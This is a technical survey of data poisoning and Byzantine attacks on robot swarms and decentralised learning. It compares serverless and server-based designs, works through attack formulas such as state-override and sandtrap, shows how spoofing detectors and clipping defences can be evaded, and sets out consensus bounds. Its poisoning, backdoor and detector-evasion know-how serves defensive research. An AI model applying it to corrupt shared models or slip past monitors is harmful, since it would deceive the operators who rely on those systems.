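# Data Poisoning in Decentralised Autonomous Swarms

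## How a swarm decides and what it means to poison its data

A swarm is a group of autonomous agents whose joint behaviour arises from local interactions, with no central controller. The agents can be wheeled robots, drones, boats or computer programs. Engineers borrowed the idea from ants and other social insects, and research on robot swarms began to grow in the early 2000s. *Security Challenges for Swarm Robotics* (Higgins, Tomlinson and Martin, 2008) lists the traits that most of the field accepts: large numbers of autonomous robots, decentralised control, collective behaviour that emerges from the robots' interactions, and short-range sensing and communication. Researchers have proposed swarms for cleaning up oil spills, disaster relief, helping hospital staff and military work.

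In a decentralised swarm, each member chooses its own actions based on its own data and its neighbours' messages, and it often has little means of checking either. Someone who can falsify this information can therefore mislead the swarm without taking control of any robot.

### One decision cycle

A drone in a swarm searching a field repeats four steps for as long as it flies. First, it senses its position by satellite navigation, and uses other instruments to measure its speed and its distance to nearby drones. Second, it shares its state by broadcasting its position, its heading and perhaps what it has found. Third, it combines the reports from its neighbourhood, meaning the members from which it receives data directly. It does this with an aggregation rule, a formula such as an average. Finally, it acts by turning, speeding up or holding its place. The cycle then starts again, with every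 drone responding to its neighbours' last move.

The rules can be very simple. In *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems*, Winfield, Harper and Nembrini describe ground robots that stay together by little more than counting, though none knows its own position. Each robot broadcasts an "I am here" message with its own identity and those of its neighbours. When it loses contact with some robot *r*, it counts how many of its remaining neighbours still have contact with *r*. If the count is at or below a threshold, normally two or three, the robot assumes that it is leaving the swarm and turns round. Once its number of connections rises again, it picks a new direction at random. If a false neighbour list pushes the count above the threshold, the robot will keep going and may lose the swarm.

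In a fleet run by one controller, the drones send their readings to a single computer, which merges them into one picture and sends each drone an order. The topology, or pattern of who can communicate with whom, is a star with the controller in the middle, whereas a swarm's topology is a mesh that changes as the members move. The controller can compare reports from opposite ends of the field, which a swarm member with half a dozen neighbours cannot do, but anyone who captures the controller controls the whole fleet. Many systems combine the two approaches, such as drones that avoid each other by local rules but take their mission from a ground station.

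### False data now and false data later

False data injection means feeding a running system false readings or messages that it acts on at once, whether or not it learns from them. Data poisoning means planting false data in what a system learns from or keeps as shared memory, so that later decisions go wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, similarly distinguishes attacks by when they happen. A poisoner inserts or modifies samples while a model is training, and other attackers alter the inputs of a model already in use. The definition for swarms has to be slightly wider, because many swarms never train a model but do keep maps, logs or trails that they consult later.

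One false report can do both kinds of harm. Suppose a drone keeps its place on a search line by flying to the average position of three neighbours, which hover at −20, 0 and 20 metres, so the average is 0. If an attacker makes the third neighbour's position read 80, the average becomes 20, and the drone flies to the 20-metre mark, where the third neighbour actually is. Shifting one of *k* reports by a distance *d* shifts the average by *d*/*k*, and nothing in the formula limits *d*. This attack is called false data injection. If the drones survive it, the harm stops when the false reports stop.

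An injection becomes data poisoning if the drones log its effects and the operators later train a model on those logs. Suppose the model predicts how far wind carries a drone from its post, and the log shows that a drone was ordered to hold at 20 metres but was recorded at 80 in a light breeze. With enough entries like that one, the model learns that a light breeze moves drones by 60 metres. Every drone that receives the model will then overcorrect, including drones that were on the ground on the day of the injection.

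Robust aggregation, which discards or limits extreme values, would have helped during flight. The median of −20, 0 and 80 is still 0, so a drone that used the median would have stayed put. But the log would contain the 80 unless somebody filtered it too.

### Where false data can enter

The attack surface is every point at which an attacker can insert or change data in a system. A swarm has seven main ones, and a centrally run fleet shares more of them than people usually assume when they contrast the two.

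| Entry point | What the attacker does | Does a centrally run fleet have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Gives a working instrument a false signal or scene | Yes |
| Messages | Forges or alters what members report | Yes, on the links to the controller |
| Marks in the environment | Adds, moves or erases trails that members follow | Only if it steers by such marks |
| Training data | Slips false examples into logs or datasets | Yes |
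| Model updates | Sends a corrupted model, or a corrupted correction to one | Yes, if members train jointly or a supplier provides the model |
| Exchanged strategies | Passes on a bad behaviour rule as a successful one | Rarely, since the controller hands out the rules |
| Shared memory | Writes a false entry into a common map or database | Yes, usually in one place |

Some robots coordinate by changing their surroundings, as ants do when they leave scent trails. Higgins and colleagues describe the environment in such a swarm as a sort of shared memory. When members learn together through federated learning, they keep their data and a central server combines their model updates. In gossip learning there is no server, and members pass models to neighbours, who merge what they receive. In swarms that evolve, members that do well pass their strategies, or behaviour rules, to others, who copy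 or recombine them. In groups of software agents, the shared memory may be a database that every agent reads and writes. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) includes the poisoning of such memory among its nine categories of risk, but its threat list was drawn up with the help of generative AI and is better read as a catalogue of possible attacks than as a record of actual ones.

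Vassilev and colleagues note that data poisoning applies to every way of training a model, so keeping a central controller does not prevent it. They add that attacks through model updates are most common in federated learning, which has a server. An attacker could also capture a robot, tamper with it and return it to the group. Higgins and colleagues thought this attack was unique to swarms, but that seems too strong, since an attacker could do the same with a drone from a centrally run fleet. They were early to spot a subtler form of poisoning. If a swarm detects intruders by learning what typical behaviour looks like, an attacker can gradually change what it learns to treat as typical and then enter undetected.

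A swarm differs from a centrally run fleet mainly in that poisoned data can enter through the traffic between members, which includes direct messages, trails and copied strategies. The centrally run fleet has a different entry point, the controller.

### What "a wider attack surface" leaves open

The common claim that decentralisation widens the attack surface conflates how many entry points there are, how much damage each allows, and how easily anyone notices it.

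A swarm usually gives an attacker more entry points than a star network does. Twenty drones with six neighbours each have 60 links between them, while connecting the same drones to a central hub takes only 20.

A false report on one of those 60 links misleads only one drone at first, while a false order from the controller can misdirect all twenty. The error may still spread, because neighbouring drones respond to the misled drone's movements. Identical drones also share weaknesses. The survey *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) warns that one flaw in drone firmware, the built-in software, can make the operator lose control of an entire swarm. Winfield and colleagues argued that a swarm has no "common-mode failure point", a single fault that brings everything down at once, because it has no hierarchy of command, but shared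 software is such a point whatever the topology.

According to *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026), a single drone often cannot reliably detect a carefully falsified satellite position. The paper proposes that a suspect drone's neighbours reconstruct its true position from the geometry of the group. This works because a lone false position conflicts with the distances that other drones measure.

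If an attacker adds the same offset *b* to every drone's satellite position, the difference between any two reported positions is (*x*₁ + *b*) − (*x*₂ + *b*) = *x*₁ − *x*₂. Every measured distance therefore still matches the reported positions, and the formation drifts away as one rigid body. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) tested this attack against a reproduction of a published detector that relies on neighbours. The detector flagged the drift only 1.7% of the time, below its 5% false-alarm rate. A central controller that compared the same distances would also miss the drift. Both would need a reference point outside the formation to detect it.

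### The belief in safety in numbers

Swarm robotics began with the assumption that large numbers and decentralised organisation are enough to protect a swarm against both broken and malicious robots. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo call this assumption "original and pivotal" to the field in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*. Winfield and colleagues wrote that fault tolerance "comes for free". In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini (2005) suggested that a swarm might even tolerate members that thwart its goal, but they analysed only random faults such as dead motors and failed radios. Most later work did not study attackers either; *The detection of malicious activities within a robotic swarm* observes that most swarm research assumes harmless surroundings.

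The assumption proved doubtful even for random faults. In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield ran ten small robots that move towards a beacon as a group, and deliberately made some of them fail. They measured how long the rest took to get clear of a failed robot, which would average 328 seconds if the failure did not slow the group at all. With one completely dead robot it took 387 seconds, only slightly longer, because a dead robot is just an obstacle. With one robot whose motors had failed but whose signals still worked, it took 879 seconds. With two such robots, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of ten runs. A partly failed robot does more harm because its neighbours still treat it as a healthy member and try to stay near it. Adding robots does not solve the problem, because larger swarms move more slowly and take longer to get clear.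 Their reliability model, built from these trials, gives a swarm of 40 only a 50% chance of working properly if each robot runs for eight hours on average before it fails.

Like the half-broken robot, a robot that lies communicates perfectly well. There are also two arithmetical reasons why a swarm's ability to survive breakdowns is weak evidence that it can survive lies.

One is independence. If each of ten robots independently fails with probability 0.1, the probability that all ten fail together is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Redundancy works because these probabilities multiply. They no longer do if an attacker finds a flaw that all ten robots share, because the same attack can then make every robot fail.

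The other difference is direction. Honest errors point in all directions and mostly cancel, so the error of an average over *n* readings shrinks roughly as 1/√*n*, but lies can all point the same way. If 100 drones average their position readings, each with a typical random error of 5 metres, the random error of the average is about half a metre. If ten of the drones shift their reports by 50 metres in the same direction, the average moves by 5 metres. With 400 drones and 40 liars, the random error halves, but the lies still shift the average by 5 metres. Robust aggregation can reduce this shift, but enlarging the swarm cannot if the share of liars stays the same. Strobel and colleagues reject the old assumption for malicious robots because earlier experiments had shown that a very small minority can disrupt a whole swarm. Their remedy makes robots pay tokens to report.

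### Byzantine members and attackers who only alter data

The standard name for the worst kind of swarm member is "Byzantine". A Byzantine member may behave in any way, including sending different lies to different neighbours. The name comes from a story that Leslie Lamport and two colleagues published in 1982, in which generals around a city must agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat, and some of them are traitors. Suppose four loyal generals favour attack and four favour retreat. If the ninth, a traitor, sends "attack" to the first four and "retreat" to the others, the first four attack without the others and are defeated. A Byzantine member need not be malicious. Strobel and colleagues apply the word to any robot that does not behave as intended, whether because of a programming error, a failed part or an attack.

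How many such members a group can withstand depends on the topology and the aggregation rule. It also matters whether the attacker has that much freedom. Someone who falsifies a drone's sensor readings does not control the drone, which still runs its proper program but reports false data. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024) treats this weaker attacker as a special case of the Byzantine one. It separates members whose entire local dataset is false from members with only some false entries, where nobody knows which entries are false. The second case is probably more common for a drone that passes through a patch of false signals.

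An attacker who can only alter data is weaker than a Byzantine one, and Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) quantified the difference in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*. They studied joint training through a central server in which *f* of *n* participants misbehave, and measured how far the trained model can change when one honest training example changes. This quantity limits how much worse the model does on new data than on its training data. When the misbehaving participants only alter data, they add a term that grows like $f/(n-f)$. When they are Byzantine and make up at least a third of the group, the added term can be as large as $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$. For 7 bad participants out of 15, the two terms are about 0.9 and 2.6, ignoring constant factors. The gap arises because a Byzantine participant can watch the others' messages and change its own false messages during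 training, whereas a data poisoner has to fix the false dataset beforehand and then let the normal training procedure run on it.

That handicap may be smaller in practice. A drone that keeps learning in flight gives the poisoner new chances to adjust the false data, which the proof assumes cannot happen. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) studied personalised federated learning, where each member trains its own model with help from the others. They proved that data poisoning alone can reproduce any attack that works by sending arbitrary updates, provided the system meets certain standard guarantees of learning well from honest data. This does not contradict Boudou and colleagues, because the two proofs concern different learning systems and different measures of harm, but it would be rash to assume that an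 attacker who never touches a drone's software can do little damage.

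## What an attacker gains in theory when there is no central server

When a group trains a model together, the damage a Byzantine member can do depends partly on who receives its messages. Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso (2023) claim in *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?* that gossip learning is always less robust than federated learning, whatever the topology and the aggregation rule. Their claim contradicts advocates of gossip learning, who often call it the more robust design because it has no server to attack.

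In both designs, each member sends out the parameters of its trained model, which are a long list of numbers. A federated server averages the lists from all members and sends every member the same global model. A gossip member averages only the lists from its own neighbourhood, so members' models differ until repeated exchanges bring them together. According to Raynal and colleagues, gossip averaging gives an attacker a larger share of each average, a choice of victims, the freedom to send each neighbour different false parameters, and a view of what the others are sending.

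### A larger share of a smaller average

When a central server averages contributions from *n* members, each member has a 1/*n* share of the result. Without a server, a member that hears from only a few neighbours gives each of them a much larger share, roughly one divided by the number of neighbours.

Suppose every message is a value from 0 to 20, receivers discard anything outside this range, and the honest values average 10. A swarm member averages five values, its own and those of four neighbours. If one neighbour falsely reports 0, the average becomes (4 × 10 + 0)/5 = 8. If the same neighbour reports 0 to a server that averages 100 values, the result is (99 × 10 + 0)/100 = 9.9, so the false report moves the swarm member's average twenty times as far as the server's.

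This comparison depends on the range limit. Without it, the liar could lower either average to 0 by reporting −40 to the swarm member or −990 to the server. Raynal and colleagues assume that the server enforces such a limit and consider this trivial to do.

The comparison also leaves out how many members each lie reaches. In a swarm of 100 where everyone has four neighbours, the liar shifts four members by 2 units each in the first round, a total of 8 units. Through the server, it shifts 99 honest members by 0.1 units each, a total of 9.9. A liar with an ordinary number of links therefore starts with no more total influence in the swarm than at the server, but it shifts each member it reaches further.

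The liar gains more if it can collect links. If it got into all 99 neighbourhoods while each honest member still averaged five values, it would shift the swarm by 198 units. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022) make the general point in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* that the weight honest members give to Byzantine members' messages matters, not the fraction of members that are Byzantine. Raynal and colleagues note that some gossip-learning algorithms let members pick their neighbours freely, which would make collecting links easy, although a drone with a short-range radio has less choice.

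Honest members can reduce an attacker's influence by listening to more neighbours. Raynal and colleagues tested this with eight honest members and one Byzantine member that tried to push the others' models apart. They kept the attacker's links fixed and added links between the honest members. The honest models ended up furthest apart when the members formed a ring and closest together when every honest member heard from every other.

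When every member is connected to every other, the liar's share falls to 1/*n*, as it does with a server, but the number of messages grows with the square of the group's size. A fully connected group of 100 sends 100 × 99 = 9,900 messages per round, whereas a server would receive 100 and send 100. Raynal and colleagues conclude that robustness and sparse communication conflict directly.

### Choosing victims and tailoring lies

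In federated learning, every member receives the same global model, so a false update affects all of them or none. In gossip learning, each member has its own model, so an attacker can corrupt one with little effect on the rest. Members with few neighbours are the most vulnerable. In the example above, if a drone at the edge of the swarm averaged only three values, one false report of 0 would lower its average from 10 to 6.7. Raynal and colleagues conclude that the training is only as robust as its least protected member.

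The attacker can also send different false updates to different neighbours, whereas a server receives only one update from it per round. To isolate this advantage, Raynal and colleagues compared a fully connected group of nine with a nine-member federated system, so that the attacker made up the same share of each. In the fully connected group, the attacker sent each member a copy of that member's own model with a little random noise added. In the federated system, it could only send the server a noisy copy of the honest average. The attack reduced accuracy more in the fully connected group.

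This is the main evidence that gossip learning is worse even at full connection, but it does not fully support that claim, because the members used plain averaging. When Raynal et al. repeated the test with two kinds of robust aggregation, the attack had little effect on the fully connected group, and accuracy stayed above 75%, very close to the federated result. He et al. also point out that when all members can communicate with each other, secure broadcast protocols can guarantee that all honest members receive identical copies of each update, which prevents an attacker from giving different members different versions. Ordinary radio has a similar effect on a small scale, because all the drones within range can hear the same broadcast.

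Lastly, an attacker in a gossip network receives its neighbours' individual models, whereas a federated member sees only the average that the server returns. An attacker who knows exactly which models the honest members are about to average can work out which message will cancel those models out.

### Cancelling the honest messages

Raynal and colleagues built two attacks on this idea. In the state-override attack, the attacker replaces a member's model with one of its own choosing. Let $\theta_j$ be the model that honest member *j* sends, and let $W_{ij}$ be the weight that member *i* gives it. The honest models, including *i*'s own, then contribute the sum $\sum_j W_{ij}\theta_j$ to *i*'s new model. If *i* gives the attacker *b* the weight $W_{ib}$, the attacker sends

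$$\theta_{b,i} = \frac{\theta_{\text{target}} - \sum_j W_{ij}\theta_j}{W_{ib}}.$$

When *i* multiplies this message by $W_{ib}$ and adds it to the honest sum, the honest sum cancels and only $\theta_{\text{target}}$ remains. In the five-value example, the four honest values of 10 contribute 8 to the average. To make the average 3, the attacker sends (3 − 8)/(1/5) = −25, which gives (40 − 25)/5 = 3. Each neighbour needs a different message, because each has a different honest sum to cancel.

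The sandtrap attack isolates one member. The attacker uses the same formula but sets the target to the victim's current model, so the victim learns nothing from its neighbours. Suppose the victim holds 9 and its three honest neighbours report 11 each. The attacker sends 3, and the average is (9 + 33 + 3)/5 = 9, which is where the victim started. The attacker sends everyone else a mixture of honest updates that leaves out the victim's, so they continue training without the victim.

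A check that values lie between 0 and 20 would reject the −25 but accept the 3. With that check and four honest 10s, the attacker could move the average only to between 8 and 12. Complete override in one step therefore needs a receiver that accepts extreme messages, while a sandtrap can sometimes work with plausible ones.

A federated attacker could also cancel the honest updates under plain averaging if it knew their sum and the server accepted a large enough message. It normally does not know the sum, and it could not target one member because the server sends the same result to every member.

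### The tests against self-centred clipping

Plain averaging is an easy target, so Raynal and colleagues tested both attacks against what they considered the best defence available, self-centred clipping. He and colleagues had proposed it and later renamed it ClippedGossip. Each member treats its own model as a trusted centre and measures how far each neighbour's model lies from it. If the distance exceeds a limit τ, the clipping radius, the member shortens the difference to τ and keeps its direction. It then takes the usual weighted average:

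$$\theta_i^{\text{new}} = \sum_j W_{ij}\,\bigl(\theta_i + \text{clip}(\theta_j - \theta_i,\ \tau)\bigr).$$

With a radius of 1, a member whose value is 10 and who receives a false value of −25 shortens the difference from −35 to −1. If the weight is one fifth, the false value moves the member by only 0.2.

In tests by Raynal and colleagues, nine members, one of them Byzantine, trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The images were divided by digit, so the members' data were very heterogeneous even without any poisoning. The members were connected either in a torus, a grid whose opposite edges join so that each member has four neighbours, or in a dumbbell, two tight groups with a thin bridge between them. The clipping radius was either fixed at 1 or set to an "ideal" value calculated from the distances between honest members. Nobody could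 calculate the ideal value in practice, because it requires knowing who is honest.

The attacker's target was a model with every parameter set to zero. The table gives the members' average accuracy after 300 rounds of training.

| Topology and radius | No attack | State-override | Sandtrap, victim | Sandtrap, other members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torus, ideal | 83.9% | 9.8% | 15.4% | 62.1% |
| Torus, fixed | 87.0% | 9.8% | 9.2% | 49.4% |
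| Dumbbell, ideal | 62.6% | 9.8% | 23.5% | 43.3% |
| Dumbbell, fixed | 80.8% | 9.8% | 9.0% | 35.3% |

The 9.8% figure is the all-zero model's score, about the same as guessing among ten digits. More importantly, all eight honest members converged on the attacker's chosen model within 150 rounds. The attacker could instead have chosen an accurate model with a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

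Clipping failed because it limits the size of each step but not the number of steps. The attacker kept pushing in one direction, and once its neighbours had moved to the target, they passed the target on to their own neighbours while following the rules. The attack worked faster against the ideal radius than against the fixed one because the ideal radius grows when members' models are far apart. The attack drove the models apart, which made the radius up to a thousand times larger than in normal training and so weakened the clipping.

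The sandtrap also harmed members it did not target, because they lost the victim's data. The damage was worst in the dumbbell, where the victim was the bridge between the two groups. With the fixed radius, the victim's own group fell to 24.7% accuracy and the other group to 45.2%.

### How far the result reaches

The attacker in these tests saw every message in the network, which Raynal and colleagues call very unlikely in practice. They point out that to override one member, the attacker needs to see only the messages that member receives. A member that links to all of the victim's neighbours can see all of these. In a radio swarm, a compromised drone flying close to its victim might overhear most of them, unless each pair of drones encrypts its messages.

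The small number of neighbours also helped the attacker. On the torus, each neighbour gave the attacker's model about a quarter of the weight it assigned to incoming models. A member with thirty neighbours would give it about a thirtieth, and the tests do not show whether clipping would still have failed in that case.

The robustness proof by He and colleagues shows only that training ends within some margin of a good solution. The margin grows when the Byzantine links have more weight, members' honest data differ more, or the network is more poorly connected. Raynal and colleagues present their result as the failure of a method with a proof of robustness, but in the tests the attacker had a large weight and the members held different digits, so even a correct guarantee could have allowed a very large error.

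That proof does not cover the fixed radius either. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) shows that no fixed radius can meet its definition of robustness, because the radius has to adapt to the messages a member receives. The paper's own rule needs only an upper limit *b* on the number of liars in a neighbourhood. In the simplest case, a member measures how far each neighbour's value is from its own and sets the radius to the 2*b*-th largest distance. If a member at 10 receives 9, 11, 12 and −25, the distances are 1, 1, 2 and 35. With *b* = 1 the radius is 2, so the −25 can have no more influence than the honest 12. A single liar cannot push this radius above the largest honest distance, however extreme its message.

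Gaucher and colleagues found their rule highly resilient on the same digit-recognition task with 26 honest members. They tested it against four attacks, including a new one that exploits weak points in the topology, but not against the state-override attack. Their results suggest that the failure of self-centred clipping does not extend to every serverless defence.

Their theory also supports part of Raynal and colleagues' argument. An honest server brings all members to the same model in one step, whereas a sparse network needs many rounds of exchange. Each round gives dishonest members another chance to add a small error, and these errors accumulate, so the honest members can end up agreeing on the wrong value.

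### When the attacker holds the server

The comparison so far assumes an honest server. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning*, that most research on attacks does the same, on the grounds that servers are well protected and harder to corrupt than members. But a corrupt server is the main risk to consider when deciding whether to have one at all.

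A server is a single point of failure. If it goes offline, joint training stops. If an attacker captures it, the damage can reach every member in the next round. He and colleagues gave this weakness as a reason for studying training without a server, and *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) also traces the interest in serverless designs to the problems of relying on a server.

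Li and colleagues describe an attack in which a corrupted server averages the honest updates, reverses the sign and sends the result back to the members. If the average update would raise a parameter by 0.2, every member is told to lower it by 0.2, or by more if the attacker scales up the reversed update. Robust aggregation at the server does not prevent this, because the attacker controls the machine that runs it.

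A captured server has all four of the advantages that Raynal and colleagues attribute to a Byzantine gossip member, and in a stronger form. It determines the whole average, not just a fraction of it. It can send individually chosen models to as many members as it likes. It also sees every member's updates, unless the members encrypt them in a way that hides them from the server.

An honest server can also spread poison quickly. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026) observe in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* that a false update the server fails to filter out reaches the entire group in a single round, whichever member sent it. In a sparse network, the update has to pass from neighbour to neighbour, and each honest member on the way mixes it with other models. They found that a backdoor on a ring survived for only some hops from its source, although an attacker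 who chooses carefully which members to compromise can recover much of the lost reach. Honest updates spread just as slowly. On a ring of 100 members, a useful update needs 50 rounds to reach the far side.

Which design is safer therefore depends on how much harder the server is to capture than a member. If the server is in a guarded building and trains a model for drones that fly over hostile ground, the centralised design may well be safer. If the server is one of the drones and runs the same software as the rest, an attacker who can capture a member can probably capture the server too, and gains far more by doing so.

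### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Raynal and colleagues' conclusion still looks right when a sparse, fixed network is compared with an honest server. Later researchers dispute how large the gap between the two is and whether better protocols can close it.

When the bad data come from members that otherwise behave honestly, removing the central server can make little difference. In *The Built-In Robustness of Decentralized Federated Averaging to Bad Data*, Sabella, Boldrini and colleagues (2025) simulated 50 members learning to read digits and altered 90% of the images of 9s to look like 4s while keeping the label "9". They then measured how well the members recognised real 4s using the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect result. When one member held all the altered images, federated learning, which uses a central server, scored 0.952 and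 gossip learning, which does not, scored 0.927. When the images were spread over 45 members, the scores were 0.666 and 0.640, a difference within the margin of error. A model trained on all the data in one place scored 0.837, which was worse than both designs when one member held the altered images but better than both when the images were spread out.

None of these members tried to cancel its neighbours' models, so the results are little evidence of what a Byzantine attacker could do. They suggest, however, that the loss of a server matters much less when the attacker can only alter data. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) studies the related case of false labels in heterogeneous data and reports that plain weighted averaging has a form of robustness that does not depend on the topology.

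Researchers also disagree about whether gossip learning has to expose individual updates. Li and colleagues describe experiments in which gossip learning leaked more private information than federated learning, and other work that found the opposite for protocols in which neighbours exchange partly disguised quantities instead of their models. Such protocols could hide the information an attacker needs for cancellation, but they could also make false updates harder for honest members to recognise. Designers are now trying to achieve both privacy and robustness, as in *Giskard* (2026), which proposes an aggregation method for large serverless networks.

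*Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) offers the most direct answer to the argument about influence and cost. It replaces the fixed neighbourhood with random sampling. In every round, each member picks a few others at random, requests their models and combines them by robust aggregation. A malicious member cannot insert itself into every neighbourhood because it has to wait to be picked. A large enough random sample also tends to contain about the same fraction of malicious members as the whole group, and the necessary sample size grows only with the logarithm of the group's size.

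In a simulation of 100,000 members, 10% of them Byzantine, 30 random contacts per member were enough to keep an honest majority in every sample for 200 rounds. That takes about 3 million messages per round, compared with about 10 billion if every member contacted every other. The accompanying proof holds even if the attackers see everything and send each victim a different lie. It shows that, with high probability, the error remaining after long training is of the same order as the best an honest server could guarantee. This weakens the claim that sparse communication must reduce robustness, but it does not show that the two designs are equal in every case, because the comparison ignores constant factors.

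In training tests with 20 members, three of them Byzantine, the members reached almost 75% accuracy at recognising small colour photographs. Contacting six others per round worked as well as contacting all 19. Small groups have little margin for unlucky draws. With 100 members, ten attackers and 15 contacts per round, El Mrini and colleagues had to allow for a member at some point drawing seven attackers in a sample of 16 that includes itself. With more than ten attackers, over half of some sample could be attackers, and robust aggregation would fail.

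The method also requires that all members share a common clock and can reach one another about equally easily. Software agents on a shared network can meet both conditions. Robots with short-range radios receive messages only from nearby members, so they cannot draw a random sample of the swarm. An attacker that stays close to its victim therefore remains one of its neighbours in every round.

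## How many compromised members a swarm can tolerate in theory

The oldest answer is that fewer than a third of the members can be compromised. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that a group whose members exchange unsigned messages can agree despite *m* compromised members only if it has at least 3*m* + 1 members in total. Agreement means that all honest members act on the same value from any given sender, and that if the sender is honest, this is the value it sent.

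A group of three drones shows why. A leader orders two followers to turn left or right, and the followers tell each other what they heard. Suppose follower 1 hears "left" from the leader, but follower 2 reports having heard "right". Follower 1 receives the same messages whether the leader or follower 2 is lying, so it has to turn left in case the leader is honest. By the same reasoning, a follower that hears "right" from the leader has to turn right. A lying leader can therefore send two honest followers in opposite directions.

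With a fourth drone, the group can tolerate one liar. Each of the three followers passes the order on to the other two, then obeys the majority of the three versions it holds. If one follower lies, each honest follower still holds two true versions and obeys the true order. If the leader lies, the honest followers all hold the same three versions and reach the same decision. The impossibility result for three members extends to larger groups. If 3*m* members could tolerate *m* liars, three members could tolerate one by each simulating *m* members, which is impossible. Requiring only rough agreement, such as attack times within ten minutes of each other, does not reduce the number of members needed.

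The method requires many messages because members must relay what they heard about what others heard. Under the paper's procedure, a swarm of ten that tolerates up to three compromised members needs 3,609 messages to share a single value.

### What a signature proves

Digital signatures remove the limit of one third. If the leader signs its orders and nobody can forge its signature, the two followers can show each other what they received. If one has a signed "left" and the other a signed "right", both know the leader lied and can apply the same fallback rule. Lamport and colleagues showed that with signatures, the honest members can agree despite any number of liars, as long as a chain of honest members links every honest pair.

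However, a signature proves only who sent a reading and that nobody changed it on the way. A drone with a spoofed satellite receiver will sign its false position with a valid key, and every other drone will verify the signature and accept the position. Lamport and colleagues noted that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their solution guarantees only that everyone uses the same ones. They recommended several separate input devices for important readings, which helps against a broken sensor but much less if one false signal spoofs all the receivers at once. Farhadkhani and colleagues similarly argue that learning systems should accept only signed training data, but that even signed data deserve limited trust, because a genuine participant may have reasons to lie.

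### Dropping the extremes

Most swarms need a cheaper method than repeated relaying. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, studied one called W-MSR, short for "weighted mean-subsequence-reduced". It requires no knowledge of the topology beyond a member's own neighbourhood. Each member assumes that at most *F* of its neighbours are lying, and in every round it does the following:

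1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Among the values above its own, it drops the *F* highest, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*. It does the same with the lowest values below its own.
3. It averages its own value with those that remain, possibly giving them different weights.

Suppose a member with the value 10 uses *F* = 1 and receives 8, 9, 11, 13 and a false 60. It drops the 60 and the 8 and averages 9, 10, 11 and 13, which gives 10.75. A plain average of all six values would have been 18.5. The member drops the honest 8 as well because it can't tell which values are false.

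A cleverer liar would report 12. The member then drops the honest 13, keeps the 12 and moves to 10.5. The false value gets through, but it lies within the range of the honest ones. The same is true of any false value that gets through, provided that no honest member has more than *F* lying neighbours. A false value above the member's own survives only if the member has dropped *F* others at least as high. At most *F* − 1 of those came from other liars, so at least one came from an honest neighbour. Honest members therefore stay within the range of the honest starting values, whatever the topology.

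This guarantee still leaves a liar some control over the result. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated 14 members with starting values between 0 and 1 and made the best-connected one lie. Under plain averaging, the liar drove the others outside that range. Under W-MSR, the others agreed on a value inside it, but the liar could still choose that value by reporting it constantly. If honest drones' estimates of a target's position along a road are spread over 500 metres, one liar may be able to make the swarm agree on any position in that stretch.

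### Which topologies allow agreement

Members that stay within the honest range may still never agree, because dropping values can split a swarm into groups that ignore each other. Suppose six honest members form a ring with the values 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 and 10, and *F* = 1. Each member at a border between the two groups drops the value of its one differing neighbour as extreme, so no member ever changes its value. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) notes that robots with too few neighbours can fail in this way even when no robot is lying.

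A property called *r*-robustness prevents such a standoff. A set of members is *r*-reachable if at least one of them has *r* or more neighbours outside the set. A topology is *r*-robust if, for any two non-empty sets with no member in common, at least one set is *r*-reachable. So if the swarm divides into two camps, at least one member receives information from *r* or more members outside its own camp.

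LeBlanc and colleagues proved that W-MSR leads to agreement if the topology is (2*F* + 1)-robust and no honest member has more than *F* lying neighbours. To see why 2*F* + 1 is enough, consider the group with the highest values, and suppose one of its honest members has 2*F* + 1 neighbours outside the group. At most *F* of these lie, so at least *F* + 1 are honest. The member drops at most *F* values below its own, so it keeps at least one honest value from outside the group, which pulls its own value down towards the others.

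For *F* = 1 the topology must be 3-robust. A ring cannot be, since each member has only two neighbours. A fully connected group of five is 3-robust because the smaller of any two non-overlapping sets has at most two members, and each of them has at least three neighbours outside the set. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (Lee and Panagou, 2025) states that a fully connected group of *n* members has a robustness of *n*/2, rounded up, and that no topology of that size is more robust.

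The (2*F* + 1) condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. A swarm can tolerate Byzantine members exactly when the honest members alone form an (*F* + 1)-robust network. In a fully connected group, this requires *n* ≥ 3*F* + 1, the same as the classical bound, so a group of four can tolerate one Byzantine member. In a sparse network, the exact condition is hard to use because it depends on where the Byzantine members are. The stricter condition covers every placement that leaves at most *F* of them in any honest member's neighbourhood.

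Compromised members do less damage if they have to send the same message to all their neighbours, as they would over a shared radio channel. With this restriction, a fully connected group of five can tolerate two compromised members, according to Lee and Panagou's figures.

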